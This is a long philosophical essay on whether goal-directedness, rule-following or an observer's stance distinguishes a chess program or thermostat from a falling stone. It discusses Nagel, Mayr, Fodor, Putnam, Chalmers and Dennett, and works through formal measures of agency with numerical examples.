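Bedau tries several readings of the condition and finds a problem with each. If it asks only for any two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band passes, because the air temperature changes its length independently of gravity. If it asks for two independent restoring forces, a steel bob swinging above a magnet passes. Nagel might instead have meant that the restoring force must be independent of whatever disturbs the system, but that would exclude real regulators, which work by matching the restoring force to the disturbance.

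Nagel's revised version makes an exception for links that the system's own organisation creates, such as the one the governor's linkage creates. Bedau answers that the bowl is organisation too, since once it shatters, pushing the marble aside no longer produces a force that returns it. A defender of Nagel can reply that a disconnected heater can still run at any temperature, while a shattered bowl leaves no restoring force to vary.

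But this reply works only because Bedau breaks the bowl. A potter could reshape it instead, and depending on the new curve, the pull back on a marble two centimetres from the centre could be strong, weak or absent. Once the shape is settled, the laws of motion determine the force, just as the laws of electricity determine the heater's output once the wiring is settled. Whether a link counts as a law of nature or as an arrangement depends on what we hold fixed, and a defender of parity can ask why we should hold the bowl fixed but not the wiring. Nagel's condition does pick out systems whose links people can easily make and unmake, but it is less clear that having a goal consists in having such links.

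Requiring the causal chain to be complicated doesn't help either. Bedau describes a pendulum that hangs from a balloon on a rubber band, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. The number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge sets the temperature of the rubber band. Despite these complications, the pendulum is no more goal-directed than an ordinary one.

Bedau concludes that a goal also requires value. If a marble in a bowl were an animal's organ of balance, it would be part of something goal-directed because it would help the animal stay upright, even though it would roll exactly as before. On this view, a falling stone contributes to a goal if someone dropped it to time the depth of a well, but not if it worked loose by itself. The household thermostat also gets its goal from its value to the people it keeps warm. This separates the thermostat from most falling stones, but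 it means that behaviour alone cannot show whether something has a goal.

### Teleomatic processes

The biologist Ernst Mayr excluded falling stones on different grounds. He called a process "teleomatic" if it reaches its end through simple laws of nature, as a rock falling in a well does. A "teleonomic" process, such as a salmon's return to the stream where it hatched, also has an end point, but an evolved program encodes that end and guides the process to it. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes Mayr as excluding teleomatic processes from the goal-directed ones, whereas Babcock and McShea cite him as counting them as a kind of teleology, but on either reading the rock lacks a program.

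*Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (Suppes, 2012) sets out several of Nagel's objections. One is that the knee-jerk reflex follows a program but isn't persistent, so following a program is not enough to give a process a goal. Okasha reports another: excluding automatic processes would also exclude the workings of a clock, which Mayr wanted to include. A grandfather clock shows the difficulty, since a slowly falling weight drives it. Nagel also complained that nobody can observe the program inside an organism. Okasha replies that this confuses how people find out whether a process has a goal with what makes it have one.

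Okasha has a different worry, that "program" is at best a metaphor for what genes do, because their activity depends so heavily on their surroundings. Okasha suggests that a better candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to bring it about. If the supposed cases of goal-directedness don't all involve such a state, they may not form a natural kind. Biologists learn nothing about how a salmon finds its stream from how a tadpole becomes a frog. The suggestion excludes the rock, which has no inner state that represents the bottom of the well. The thermostat is a harder case. Tugby cites the philosopher Frederick Adams's proposal that the dial's position represents the target temperature, and notes the objection that only organisms, and perhaps some computers, can represent anything.

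In a 1961 passage that Suppes quotes, Nagel recalls that physicists before Newton regarded falling bodies as goal-directed because they believed everything has a natural place. People stopped seeing a goal there as they learned more physics. Mayr's term "teleomatic" may therefore mark a special kind of process, or it may only mark processes whose physics is simple and familiar. In the second case, a chess program could lose its goal as falling bodies did, once someone understood its code well enough.

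### A goal without agency

Babcock and McShea instead accept that the rock has a goal, but deny that this makes it much of an agent. In their field theory, a goal-directed thing is a small entity guided by a larger physical structure that contains it, called a field. The field need not have desires. For the dung beetle, the field is the pattern of polarised light in the sky. When experimenters fitted beetles with shields that blocked their view overhead, the beetles could no longer navigate away from the dung pile. Babcock and McShea argue that guidance has to come from a larger structure, because a beetle that only followed a stored sequence of steps could not get back on course after even one knock.

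The rock fits the same pattern. Gravity surrounds it and directs it towards the bottom of the well, so it is minimally goal-directed. But the field lies outside the rock, and the rock directs nothing inside itself. For Babcock and McShea, agency is self-direction, which requires larger structures within a system to control smaller ones, in the weak sense of control.

In their example, a rip current drags one swimmer away from the shore, while another swims out to escape some noisy children. Both are goal-directed on this theory, but only the second is acting as an agent in getting away from the shore. The current guides the first swimmer from outside. In the second, a large pattern of brain activity (roughly, wanting quiet) directs a smaller centre for movement, which in turn directs the muscles.

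A system has more agency when it has more layers and more hierarchies running side by side. The bacterium *E. coli* has some agency, with a cell wall around its cytoplasm, a genome within the cytoplasm, and a flagellum that it drives. A dung beetle has much more, because the part of its brain that receives visual signals directs a central region, which directs smaller slices within itself, and so on down to the legs. Other systems steer the beetle around obstacles, respond to smells, and manage its growth and repair. Babcock and McShea add that deep nesting makes a high degree of control likely but doesn't guarantee it.

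The theory does not require an agent to be alive. Warm, wet air rising from a tropical ocean directs a hurricane from outside, which gives the storm no more agency than the rock. But once the hurricane has formed an eye and an eye wall, its own rotation directs them, so Babcock and McShea conclude that it has some agency. Bedau, by contrast, holds that a whirlpool in a draining bath has no interests for the inflow of water to serve, and the same could be said of a hurricane.

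If a hurricane has some agency because its rotating air directs its eye, the solar system ought to have some too, because the Sun's gravity directs the planets. The Earth and a falling rock also form a system in which a larger structure directs a smaller part, so that system would be an agent to some degree, even though the rock itself would still not be much of one. Babcock and McShea accept that boundaries can be difficult to draw, as with ants and their colony, and that agency is uncertain in such cases. This uncertainty matters a good deal for the parity argument, because gravity is external to the rock but internal to the system that contains it.

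The weak definition of control also causes problems inside the boundary. In a hurricane, air rising in the eye wall releases heat that helps maintain the winds, so changes in the part also show up in the whole. When a rock rolls, its spin reliably determines how every grain in it moves. Babcock and McShea say that a rock has no "significant" internal hierarchy, which is surely right in some sense, but not in a sense that the weak definition provides.

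### The wandering bacterium

*E. coli* swims in straight runs of about a second, separated by brief tumbles that leave it pointing in a random direction. In a food gradient, its runs last longer when it is heading towards more food, so on average it moves up the gradient. Without a gradient, it wanders. Babcock and McShea hold that the wandering bacterium has more agency than the one following a gradient, because nothing external is directing it. By their reasoning, a beetle that cannot see the sky also has more agency than one that can.

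They know how odd this sounds and defend it. Agency, they argue, is like many other biological properties in doing most good at a moderate level. A bacterium that stays outside every food gradient is fully an agent, and it starves. They compare it to a person living beyond the reach of any law, who is freer than a citizen but not necessarily better off. (Accounts that tie agency to self-maintenance would probably give the opposite verdict, since the wandering does nothing at that moment to keep the bacterium alive.)

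Another difficulty is that the theory measures agency both by how much control goes on inside a system and by how much of the control over the system comes from inside. The beetle outranks the bacterium by the first measure. The wandering bacterium outranks the climbing one only by the second, because it has the same machinery in both cases. The measures conflict when a beetle under an open sky is compared with a bacterium outside any gradient. The beetle has far more internal control, but the bacterium has a larger share of the control over where it goes. Babcock and McShea's comparisons hold other things equal, so they don't settle cases like this one.

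The second measure also scores a broken thermostat higher than a working one. If a thermostat loses its sensor signal and starts switching the heater at random, the room directs it less, so its share of control over its own switching goes up. Yet it controls nothing in the strong sense of control. The second measure tracks independence from the surroundings, and a good controller lacks much of that independence because its actions have to depend on the thing it controls.

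### Nesting in software

Babcock and McShea don't discuss software, but their theory doesn't require life, so it ought to apply to software too. A programmer could put the one-line program that runs a heater inside a function, put that function inside another that only calls it, and continue until there were ten layers. The room would behave exactly as before, and many compilers, which translate code for a chip, would remove the extra layers. Nesting in the program's text therefore can't be what matters, because then anyone could create agency by adding empty functions.

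The chip has more literal nesting, since transistors make up logic gates, which make up larger circuits. Babcock and McShea do think of fields as physical structures that surround what they direct, but one chip can run both the heater program and a chess program on the same physical layers. A routine that calls another also doesn't have to be larger than it or surround it in space.

A better candidate is one control loop that sets the target for another. In some heating systems, an outer loop compares the room's temperature with the thermostat's setting and chooses a target temperature for the radiator water, and an inner loop keeps the water at that target. If the room is two degrees too cold, the outer loop might raise the target from 50 to 60 °C. Changes in the outer loop reliably show up in the inner one, which is what Babcock and McShea mean by control. The ten empty functions don't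 count, because none of them has a setting of its own to change. By this standard, the one-line program has at most one layer, so its agency is close to the rock's, and the two-loop system has slightly more agency than the program.

A chess program is harder to classify. To look six moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, it typically uses a routine that calls itself six levels deep. The upper levels pass down limits on which positions are worth examining, and the lower levels pass back scores. Changing one number from six to twelve doubles the depth of nesting. If that also doubles the program's agency, agency is very easy to increase. If it doesn't, because the new levels only repeat the same rule, the theory needs a criterion for which layers count as different. The need for one is easy to overlook in the beetle, because its eyes, brain and legs so obviously do different jobs.

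## Is running an algorithm different from obeying a law of nature?

A programmer wrote every layer of a chess program, but nobody wrote anything for the stone. This suggests a simpler difference, that a machine follows rules while a stone merely conforms to them. Mayr excluded the rock in the well for a similar reason, that it has no program. But we still need to explain what it means for a machine to follow a rule.

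### Planets and thermostats

The philosopher Jerry Fodor distinguished following a rule from obeying a law of nature in *The Language of Thought* (1975), which defends the view that thinking is a kind of computation. He imagined a critic who objects that if brains can follow rules unconsciously, planets might as well be following Kepler's laws, which describe their orbits. Fodor replied that a representation of the rule is one of the causes of a rule-follower's behaviour (quoted in Tanney, *Ryle's Regress and the Philosophy of Cognitive Science*, 2009). A planet's orbit results from the Sun's pull and the planet's speed, and no structure that encodes Kepler's laws is among its causes.

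Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, makes much the same distinction. Nobody in mechanics asks whether a planet uses Newton's equations or Hamilton's reformulation of them, because both predict the same motion and nothing in the planet corresponds to the notation. If a system encodes its rules explicitly, the notation matters, because parts of the written rule correspond to parts of the system. If someone can add or delete one rule without changing the others, that is a sign that the system contains separate rules.

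Suppose two thermostats keep identical rooms at 20 °C, one with a bimetal strip and the other with a chip whose memory holds the one-line heater program. The chip stores 20 in binary, as 10100. If a fault flips the leading digit, the memory holds 00100, which is 4, and the room cools to 4 °C before the heater comes on. The stored rule is therefore among the causes of what the chip does. The bimetal thermostat's dial may represent the target temperature, as Adams proposed, but no part of that thermostat represents the instruction to heat a room that is colder than the target. By Fodor's standard, the chip follows a rule and the strip only conforms to one, even though both keep their rooms at the same temperature.

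A chess program can run an algorithm and also conform to a rule it doesn't contain, as objects do with a law of nature. In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) discusses Dennett's story about a programmer who said of a rival's program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The rival program contained no such rule. Cummins suggests how the habit might arise. The program may consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only when no other move scores well enough. If the scoring rewards aggressive moves, few opening moves will score well, so the program will reach the queen too soon. The habit could also depend as much on the opponents as on the program, if the program has weak tactics for holding the centre and good opponents keep exploiting them until only the queen can protect its knights.

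So the program follows its scoring rule, but its play with the queen only fits a pattern, as the motion of Fodor's planets does. Fodor's test sorts regularities in behaviour, and a single machine or person can show both kinds. Pylyshyn's example in people is early vision, which works as if it assumed that light usually comes from above, though nobody thinks the visual system consults a statement of that assumption.

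Cummins also doubts that a program represents even the rules written in it. If the chess program did contain an instruction to bring the queen out early, it would execute that instruction without being able to reason about it or revise it. Cummins compares this to a rubber band, which "executes" the rule *if pulled, then stretch*, and to masses that draw together. A separate program, the interpreter, reads the chess program's written rules and carries them out one by one. If engineers built the same chess program directly into a circuit, it would play the same chess without any written rules to read.

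Fodor accepts part of this. Every computer has a machine language whose instructions correspond directly to its physical operations. At that level, physics alone makes the machine do what the instructions require, so a rule-follower conforms to physical law just as a planet does. This alone doesn't show that running an algorithm is the same as obeying a law of nature, because a whole system can have properties that its parts lack.

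Tanney objects to calling any of this rule-following. People can misread, misapply or ignore a recipe, but nothing can disobey a law of nature, and a computer must do what its instructions require unless it breaks down. Tanney says that if anyone follows a rule here, it is the designer. The faulty thermostat partly supports this. With 4 in its memory, the chip does what its memory and the laws of physics determine, and it is wrong only by the standard of someone who wanted 20. But Fodor's causal point doesn't depend on the chip having its own standards. Changing one stored digit changes the room's temperature, whereas a planet's orbit doesn't depend on any stored digit that someone could change.

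### Does a rock run every program?

All this assumes that there is a fact about which program a machine is running. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary object runs every program of a simple type called a finite-state automaton. This is an abstract machine with a limited list of states and a rule for which state comes next. Putnam began with automata that take no input. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the proof before criticising it.

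The proof relies on the physical assumption that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation and gravity from its changing surroundings keep affecting it. For example, a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 can be matched to an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. If s₁ is the rock's physical condition during the first minute, s₂ during the second, and so on up to s₇, we can define A as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". Over the seven minutes, the rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the automaton does. With other groupings, the same rock matches any other automaton without inputs.

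A falling stone will do as well. Let A mean "heater on" and B mean "heater off", and divide the two-metre fall into four equal times:

| Time since release | Distance fallen | State |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.16 s | 0 to 12.5 cm | A (on) |
| 0.16 to 0.32 s | 12.5 to 50 cm | B (off) |
| 0.32 to 0.48 s | 50 to 112.5 cm | A (on) |
| 0.48 to 0.64 s | 112.5 to 200 cm | B (off) |

On this reading the stone runs a program for switching a heater on and off, although there is no heater anywhere near it.

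In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a 1990 address to American philosophers, Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him. He argued that some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same form as WordStar, a word processor of the time, so the wall was running WordStar by the textbook definition of computation. If Putnam and Searle are right, "it runs a program" is true of everything and cannot distinguish a chess computer from a stone.

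### How much does Chalmers's reply restore?

Chalmers replies that Putnam has matched the rock to one run of the automaton, not to the automaton itself. To run a program, a system in the state corresponding to A must *always* go on to the state corresponding to B, including in situations that could arise but never do. The falling stone fails this test if someone could catch it after 30 centimetres, when it is in state B, because it would then never go on to A. An automaton may also have states that it doesn't enter on a particular run, and Putnam's groupings don't match those states to anything in the rock.

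Chalmers then shows that a defender of Putnam can easily repair the proof by requiring the object to contain a clock and a dial. A clock is any part that goes reliably through a sequence of states whatever happens around it. A dial is any part that stays in whichever of many positions someone puts it, such as a mark on a rock. The clock supplies reliable steps, and the unused dial positions supply the automaton states that the run never reaches. Chalmers proves that any such object runs every automaton without inputs. He takes this to show only how little structure these automata have, since each follows a fixed track that ends in a loop, as a wind-up toy could.

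The test is harder to pass when a program takes inputs, because what happens next must depend on them. The stone in the table goes through the same sequence in a cold room as in a warm one, so it doesn't run the heater program. The wall doesn't run WordStar either, because no keystroke would produce the right change in its molecules.

Suppose one machine answers zero to every number, and another works out whether the number is prime and then answers zero regardless. Chalmers finds that if the first machine also has a dial and keeps a record of all its inputs, it counts as running the prime-testing automaton. The record gives every history of inputs its own physical state, and these states can then be grouped to match the automaton's. Chalmers calls the result counterintuitive and attributes it to using automata whose states have no parts.

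The remedy is to describe a program's state as a set of parts, each in its own region of the machine, and to require the right result for every combination of the parts' states. A chess program might store the contents of each of the 64 squares separately. If someone changed only the square that held a bishop, the later calculations would have to change as the program prescribes. A fake could meet this requirement only if each of its parts recorded the previous state of all the others. With three parts, its records would triple in length at every step. After a hundred steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer, so no such fake could exist in our universe for long.

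Chalmers admits that the account isn't finished. It still counts these impossibly large objects as running the program, and its requirement of separate regions seems too strict for ordinary computers, which move data around in memory. It also allows one object to run several programs at once. The philosopher Shagrir argues that existing theories, including Chalmers's, allow this even for complex automata. An object may therefore be running more than one program, but there is still a definite answer to whether it is running a particular one, and a rock is not running a chess program.

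Searle would object to this. In the address, he grants that a stricter definition, one that mentions causal relations among program states, could probably exclude the wall, but he insists that computation would still depend on an observer who treats physical states as symbols. He compares this to a rock shaped like a chair, which functions as a chair only for someone who uses it as one. This is persuasive about what the states mean, since nothing in a chip's voltages makes them stand for a queen instead of a tax rate. Stabler (1981), in *Issues in the Foundations of Cognitive Psychology*, similarly holds that people interpret a computer's memory and the computer does not. But how changing one voltage would affect the others doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, and Chalmers's test requires only that pattern of effects.

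Unrealised possibilities clearly matter for control. On a mild day, a working thermostat and one with a cut wire both leave the heater off, but the working one is still regulating the room, because it would have switched the heater on if the temperature had dropped. The reply that unrealised possibilities shouldn't matter has some force for minds, which the debate is mainly about. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, on which every open system goes through the states of a given automaton's run over a finite time. Chalmers mentions Tim Maudlin's related argument that blocking a connection which is idle at the time could hardly remove someone's conscious experience.

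### Does a stone compute its own fall?

Chalmers uses gravity as the model to explain what makes a connection between states reliable enough. The law of gravity is a law because it holds in all circumstances, not just between 12:00 and 12:07 today. The test therefore requires the parts of a computer to be as dependable as gravity. Gravity itself passes, which is a problem for anyone who hoped to use the test to separate algorithms from laws of nature.

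A stone can run the heater program, at least in its bare form. The program has two states, and the input alone determines the next one: "cold" leads to "on" and "warm" leads to "off". Suppose that every few seconds someone either lifts a stone to shoulder height and holds it there, or leaves it unsupported. "Lift" leads to "up" and "leave" leads to "down". These transitions hold for every combination of state and input, so the stone passes the test that Putnam's rock failed. One can object that a lifting hand is not a temperature reading and a raised stone is not a source of heat. Chalmers and Putnam both say there must be limits on what can count as an input or an output. But then those limits are what separate the stone from the thermostat, since the pattern of computation is the same.

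That is still very different from computing a trajectory. Searle says that a nail doesn't compute how far to go into a board from the force of the hammer and the density of the wood, although it may be useful to describe it that way. The same is true of the stone, and comparing it with a computer that does calculate the fall helps to show why.

One program might use the formula t = √(2h/g), where h is the height, and get 0.64 seconds in a single calculation. Another might update the stone's speed and height every thousandth of a second and reach the ground after about 639 steps. Halving the step would roughly double the second program's work. There is a fact about which method a computer is using, but no such fact about the stone, for the reason Pylyshyn gives about planets. The programs can also be wrong. If someone enters the Moon's gravity by mistake, both will give times that are far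 too long. The stone has no stored value of g that could differ from the real one.

A person with a stopwatch and a tall enough building could use falling stones to find square roots. Ignoring air resistance, the time a stone takes to fall is proportional to the square root of the height, so a fall from eight metres takes twice as long as a fall from two. The stone falls the same way when nobody is timing it, so whatever makes this a calculation comes from the person.

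### Computing and controlling

A stored rule that helps to cause behaviour is a difference in kind, and it is the principled difference needed to answer the parity argument. But it doesn't separate controllers from everything else. The bimetal strip and Watt's governor both regulate without a stored rule. If the chip thermostat is disconnected from its heater and fed a recording of yesterday's temperatures, it controls nothing, even though it still runs the same program with the same stored rule.

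Under Chalmers's test, a chess program has an elaborate structure of parts and possible inputs that a falling stone lacks, and whether an object has that structure is an objective matter. But the stone does run some very simple automata, so both count as running an algorithm. To exclude the stone, we would have to say how complex the algorithm must be, which is the sort of threshold the parity argument requires.

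Searle's address helps explain why computing is different from controlling. People define thermostats and carburettors by their physical effects, but they define computers by patterns of 0s and 1s that almost any material could carry. Trained pigeons could in principle run a program, but nobody could make a carburettor out of them. Control in the strong sense is like a carburettor in that it depends on physical effects, whether a program or a strip of metal produces them.

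Agency may depend more closely on the algorithm than control does. In Fodor's model of considered action, the agent lists the available options, predicts what each would lead to, ranks the results and chooses accordingly. A classic chess program does almost exactly this. A table listing the program's reply to every possible sequence of moves would be too large to build. If it existed, though, it would produce the same moves and so control the game as much as the program does, without predicting or ranking anything.

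If being an agent means predicting and ranking options, the chess program might be an agent but the table could not be. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave a reason to doubt that intelligent action requires these steps. People can predict and rank well or badly, so if every intelligent act needed intelligent deliberation first, no one could ever begin. Fodor answers that the model describes how human beings in fact act rationally, not what rationality means. Tanney replies that no one has given us a reason to think human beings must do it that way. A driver who brakes for a child without weighing the options has still acted. Since the program and the table make the same moves, anyone who calls only the program an agent has to explain what predicting and ranking add.

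## Is the difference only in how an observer describes the system?

Dennett holds that something has beliefs and desires if treating it as though it had them predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. The chess program and the impossibly large table of replies make the same moves, so someone who sees only the board will predict them in the same way. Both would therefore count as wanting to win by Dennett's criterion. If agency works this way, the principled difference that the parity argument demands may lie in which description of a system works best.

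### Three stances

Dennett first presented the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971). In *True Believers* (1981), he distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses its make-up and the laws of physics, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The design stance assumes that it will work as designed. You can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it, but if someone has filled the clock with liquid helium, you have to go back to the physics.

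Taking the intentional stance means treating a thing as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett estimates that in a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves are worth considering. Someone who assumes that a chess computer wants to win can ignore the others, and nobody could predict its moves as well by calculating voltages. The method also has some success with clams and even with lightning. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking the second best.

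Dennett puts the thermostat near the lower limit of things worth treating as if they had beliefs and desires. We could credit it with about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or the boiler is on, and fewer desires. Even that is too generous, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or a boiler. If someone connected it to different equipment, the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

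Engineers could give the thermostat a way to see when occupants are shivering, enough knowledge of geography to expect cold in Winnipeg in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. With each addition, it becomes harder to use the device for anything except heating a room, and more reasonable to say that its internal states are about heat. Dennett finds no "magic moment" at which real representation begins. The differences between thermostats and people are very large, but they are differences of degree, so Dennett accepts something close to premise 3 of the parity argument.

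Dennett also sees that the method could apply to everything. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett rejects this description because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs and desires to match.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett looks for a goal that unifies the facts about a system's behaviour. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different sensations. Its physiology is unlikely to show what these episodes have in common that its other behaviour lacks, but the goal of getting food does. Attributing a goal to an ordinary thermostat adds little, because the bending of one metal strip already explains every time it switches.

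### Goals that fit any behaviour

The stone is a harder case than the lectern, because physics already has a description of its fall that sounds like the pursuit of a goal. At each moment, take the stone's kinetic energy minus its potential energy, ½mv² − mgh, where h is its height. Add this up over the whole fall, and the total is called the action:

S = ∫ (½mv² − mgh) dt

The stone falls two metres in 0.64 seconds. Of all the paths it could take between the same two points in that time, it follows the path of stationary action, which means that a very small change to the path makes no difference to the action, to a first approximation. In this case, the stationary path also has the lowest action. For a one-kilogram stone, the action is about −4.2 joule-seconds for the real fall and −3.1 for a descent at a steady 3.1 metres per second. So we could say that the stone is trying to keep its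 action low, and we would predict its path exactly.

There are even easier ways to attribute a goal to a system. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. If we assign 1 to whatever a system actually does and 0 to everything else, the system maximises utility perfectly. If we assign 0 to everything, all behaviours do equally well. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this all-zero function has been a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer goals from behaviour, since the field began.

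In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove more generally that every system can be described as acting optimally towards at least one goal in some environment, though the description may be trivial. They describe a system by the actions it would take after any sequence of inputs. An observer imagines an environment for the system, including a condition that counts as success, and may attribute that environment and goal to it if no other way of acting would give a higher probability of ever succeeding.

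Requiring a goal for which the system's behaviour is the only best behaviour doesn't separate a stone, a thermostat and an ordinary chess program either. McGregor and colleagues show that exactly the deterministic systems meet this stricter requirement, and all three are deterministic for practical purposes. A system that acts at random can't be uniquely best, because if mixing two actions does as well as possible, always taking one of them would do equally well. Limits on memory can create exceptions.

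Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, also consider the system's internal states. These must change as a rational agent's beliefs about hidden facts would, and the system's actions must be the best ones given those beliefs. These requirements rule out more systems, but McGregor and colleagues note that the formal conditions for reading internal states as consistent beliefs are fairly weak, and that a system that allows one such reading also allows others.

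### Comparing agents with devices

These results show only that some goal will fit. The comparison that Orseau and colleagues propose asks whether a goal describes a system better than a mechanical rule does. They call a system a device if we describe it directly by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if we describe it by a goal and nearly optimal action towards that goal. Given a record of inputs x and outputs y, they calculate how probable each type of description makes the outputs:

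M_d = Σ w_d · d(y | x) for devices

M_g = Σ w_u · π_u(y | x) for agents

Here d is one possible rule, u is one possible goal, and π_u is the behaviour of an agent that pursues u but sometimes makes mistakes. The weights w show how plausible each rule or goal is before the evidence comes in. If agents and devices are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

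Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. A device sees only what is directly in front of it and remembers only its last move. That gives 24 situations, and about 280 trillion rules that assign one of four moves to each. An agent has the goal of reaching one particular balloon. The scores below are negative log likelihoods, so a lower score means a better explanation, and each point lower multiplies the odds in that explanation's favour by about 2.7.

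| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for device |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| Reaching the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for device |
| Moving at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for device |

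The roundabout route counts as stronger evidence of agency than the direct one, even though it took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the wasted steps. The random walk lasted 100 steps, and treating all four moves as equally likely would score 138.6, better than either type of description. So "12 to 1 for device" means only that a device explains the walk slightly better than an agent does, though neither explains it well.

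The verdicts also depend on which descriptions are considered. The list of possible goals contains only balloons, so the wall-follower can't be described as an agent whose goal is to stay near walls. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. Agents that keep a single goal explain this path worse than devices do (92.14 against 64.49), which gives odds of about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device. When Orseau and colleagues let agents change their goals occasionally, the agent score for the same path fell to 30.30, and the odds became about 700 trillion to one that the triangle is an agent.

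Orseau and colleagues discuss the stone and the thermostat only informally. They suggest that the thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanism "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple to describe. In contrast, a mechanical description of the part of the go program AlphaGo that proposes moves without looking ahead would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. By the same reasoning, there is a strong case for calling the table of chess replies an agent, even though it neither predicts nor ranks anything.

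Their formulas are easy to apply to a thermostat, and they can indeed give its record almost the same probability whether it is described as a device or as an agent. Suppose the record contains ten cold readings, each followed by "on", and ten warm ones, each followed by "off". If a device can have any rule for cold and any rule for warm, the device mixture gives this record a probability of 1 in 121. An agent mixture whose only goal is to stay near the set point gives it 1 in 21, so the record favors the agent description by nearly 6 to 1. But if that goal is one of six equally weighted goals and none of the others fits, the agent mixture's probability drops to about 1 in 126, almost the same as the device mixture's. With a hundred readings of each kind, it would take about fifty goals to make the two probabilities equal.

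Orseau and colleagues say that a goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why the stone's path is a parabola, which Newtonian physics predicts directly. That is a good reason to reject this goal, but the goal of keeping the action stationary does give the parabola, and takes no longer to state than Newton's law. If the list of goals may include it, the stone is on the knife edge too. One reply is that the action principle, as stated above, requires specifying where and when the stone lands, whereas Newton's law requires only its initial position and velocity. But the two are mathematically equivalent, so it would be better to have another reason to leave that goal off the list.

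The observer must also choose how to weight the possible descriptions. In theory, an observer could consider every possible device program and halve a program's weight for each extra bit of length. But one of those programs is an interpreter that takes any goal and works out the best actions. Any agent can therefore be described as a device by adding at most the length of the interpreter to its description as an agent, which limits how strong the evidence for agency can be. Penalising slow programs as well weakens this effect, but the formula has no such penalty for an agent's planning, so the agent description may then come out ahead for every system. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to complicated goals to compensate.

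### Measuring goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) compare goal-based predictions with chance rather than with mechanical rules. They count a system as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that assuming it optimises that function predicts its choices better than random guessing would.

Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. For each level of success the mouse might have, they find the most random behaviour that achieves it, to avoid assuming anything beyond the goal. For a single choice, this behaviour picks an option of expected utility U with probability proportional to e^(βU), where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. They then choose the β that best predicts what the mouse does.

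If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best value is ln 2, which makes the right direction four times as likely as the wrong one. The average log probability of its choices is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½, or −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69. One that moves at random scores 0, as does any system that can't affect whether the goal comes about. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its failure is just as unlikely to be an accident.

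MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure on a small grid where a program had to reach a goal square without being blown over a cliff. The score fell as they made the program's moves more random. It also fell as they enlarged the goal area, since reaching an easy target is weak evidence of trying to reach it.

On this measure, any deterministic system gets the maximum score for the trivial goal of doing exactly what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues recommend measuring goals over other variables, such as the state of its surroundings. This is a reason to leave stationary action off the list, because the action depends only on the stone's own motion. By contrast, the thermostat's goal is about the room, and the chess program's is about a game in which an opponent makes half the moves.

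A stone can still score well if we choose its options carefully. Suppose the goal is for it to reach the ground. If its options are to drift left, drift right or fall straight down, it reaches the ground in every case and scores 0. If its options are to fall, hover or rise, it always falls, the only option that gets it there, and it scores ln 3, or 1.10, which is more than the perfect mouse. If we exclude hovering because a stone can't hover, we must also exclude a cold metal strip leaving its switch open, because it can't do that unless someone rewires it. We therefore have to decide what to hold fixed, which is the same problem we had with Nagel's independent variables.

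Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise the measure using similar cases. In one, a stone replaces the mouse and can't move. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. In both, they argue, random behaviour is indistinguishable from optimal behaviour. This seems less damaging than they suggest. If no choice affects the outcome, every behaviour scores 0, which we can read as no evidence of a goal. They grant that the original proof may already exclude the stone, but say that whether it excludes the black hole depends on how we formalise "affecting" the outcome.

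Rajcic and Søgaard's stronger objection is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and a tennis player may want to win or to win by a certain margin. The same movements may fit all of these goals. They conclude that a score shows how well a formal model fits a system, and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The first claim seems right, but how well a model fits a system can be an objective fact once someone has specified the model.

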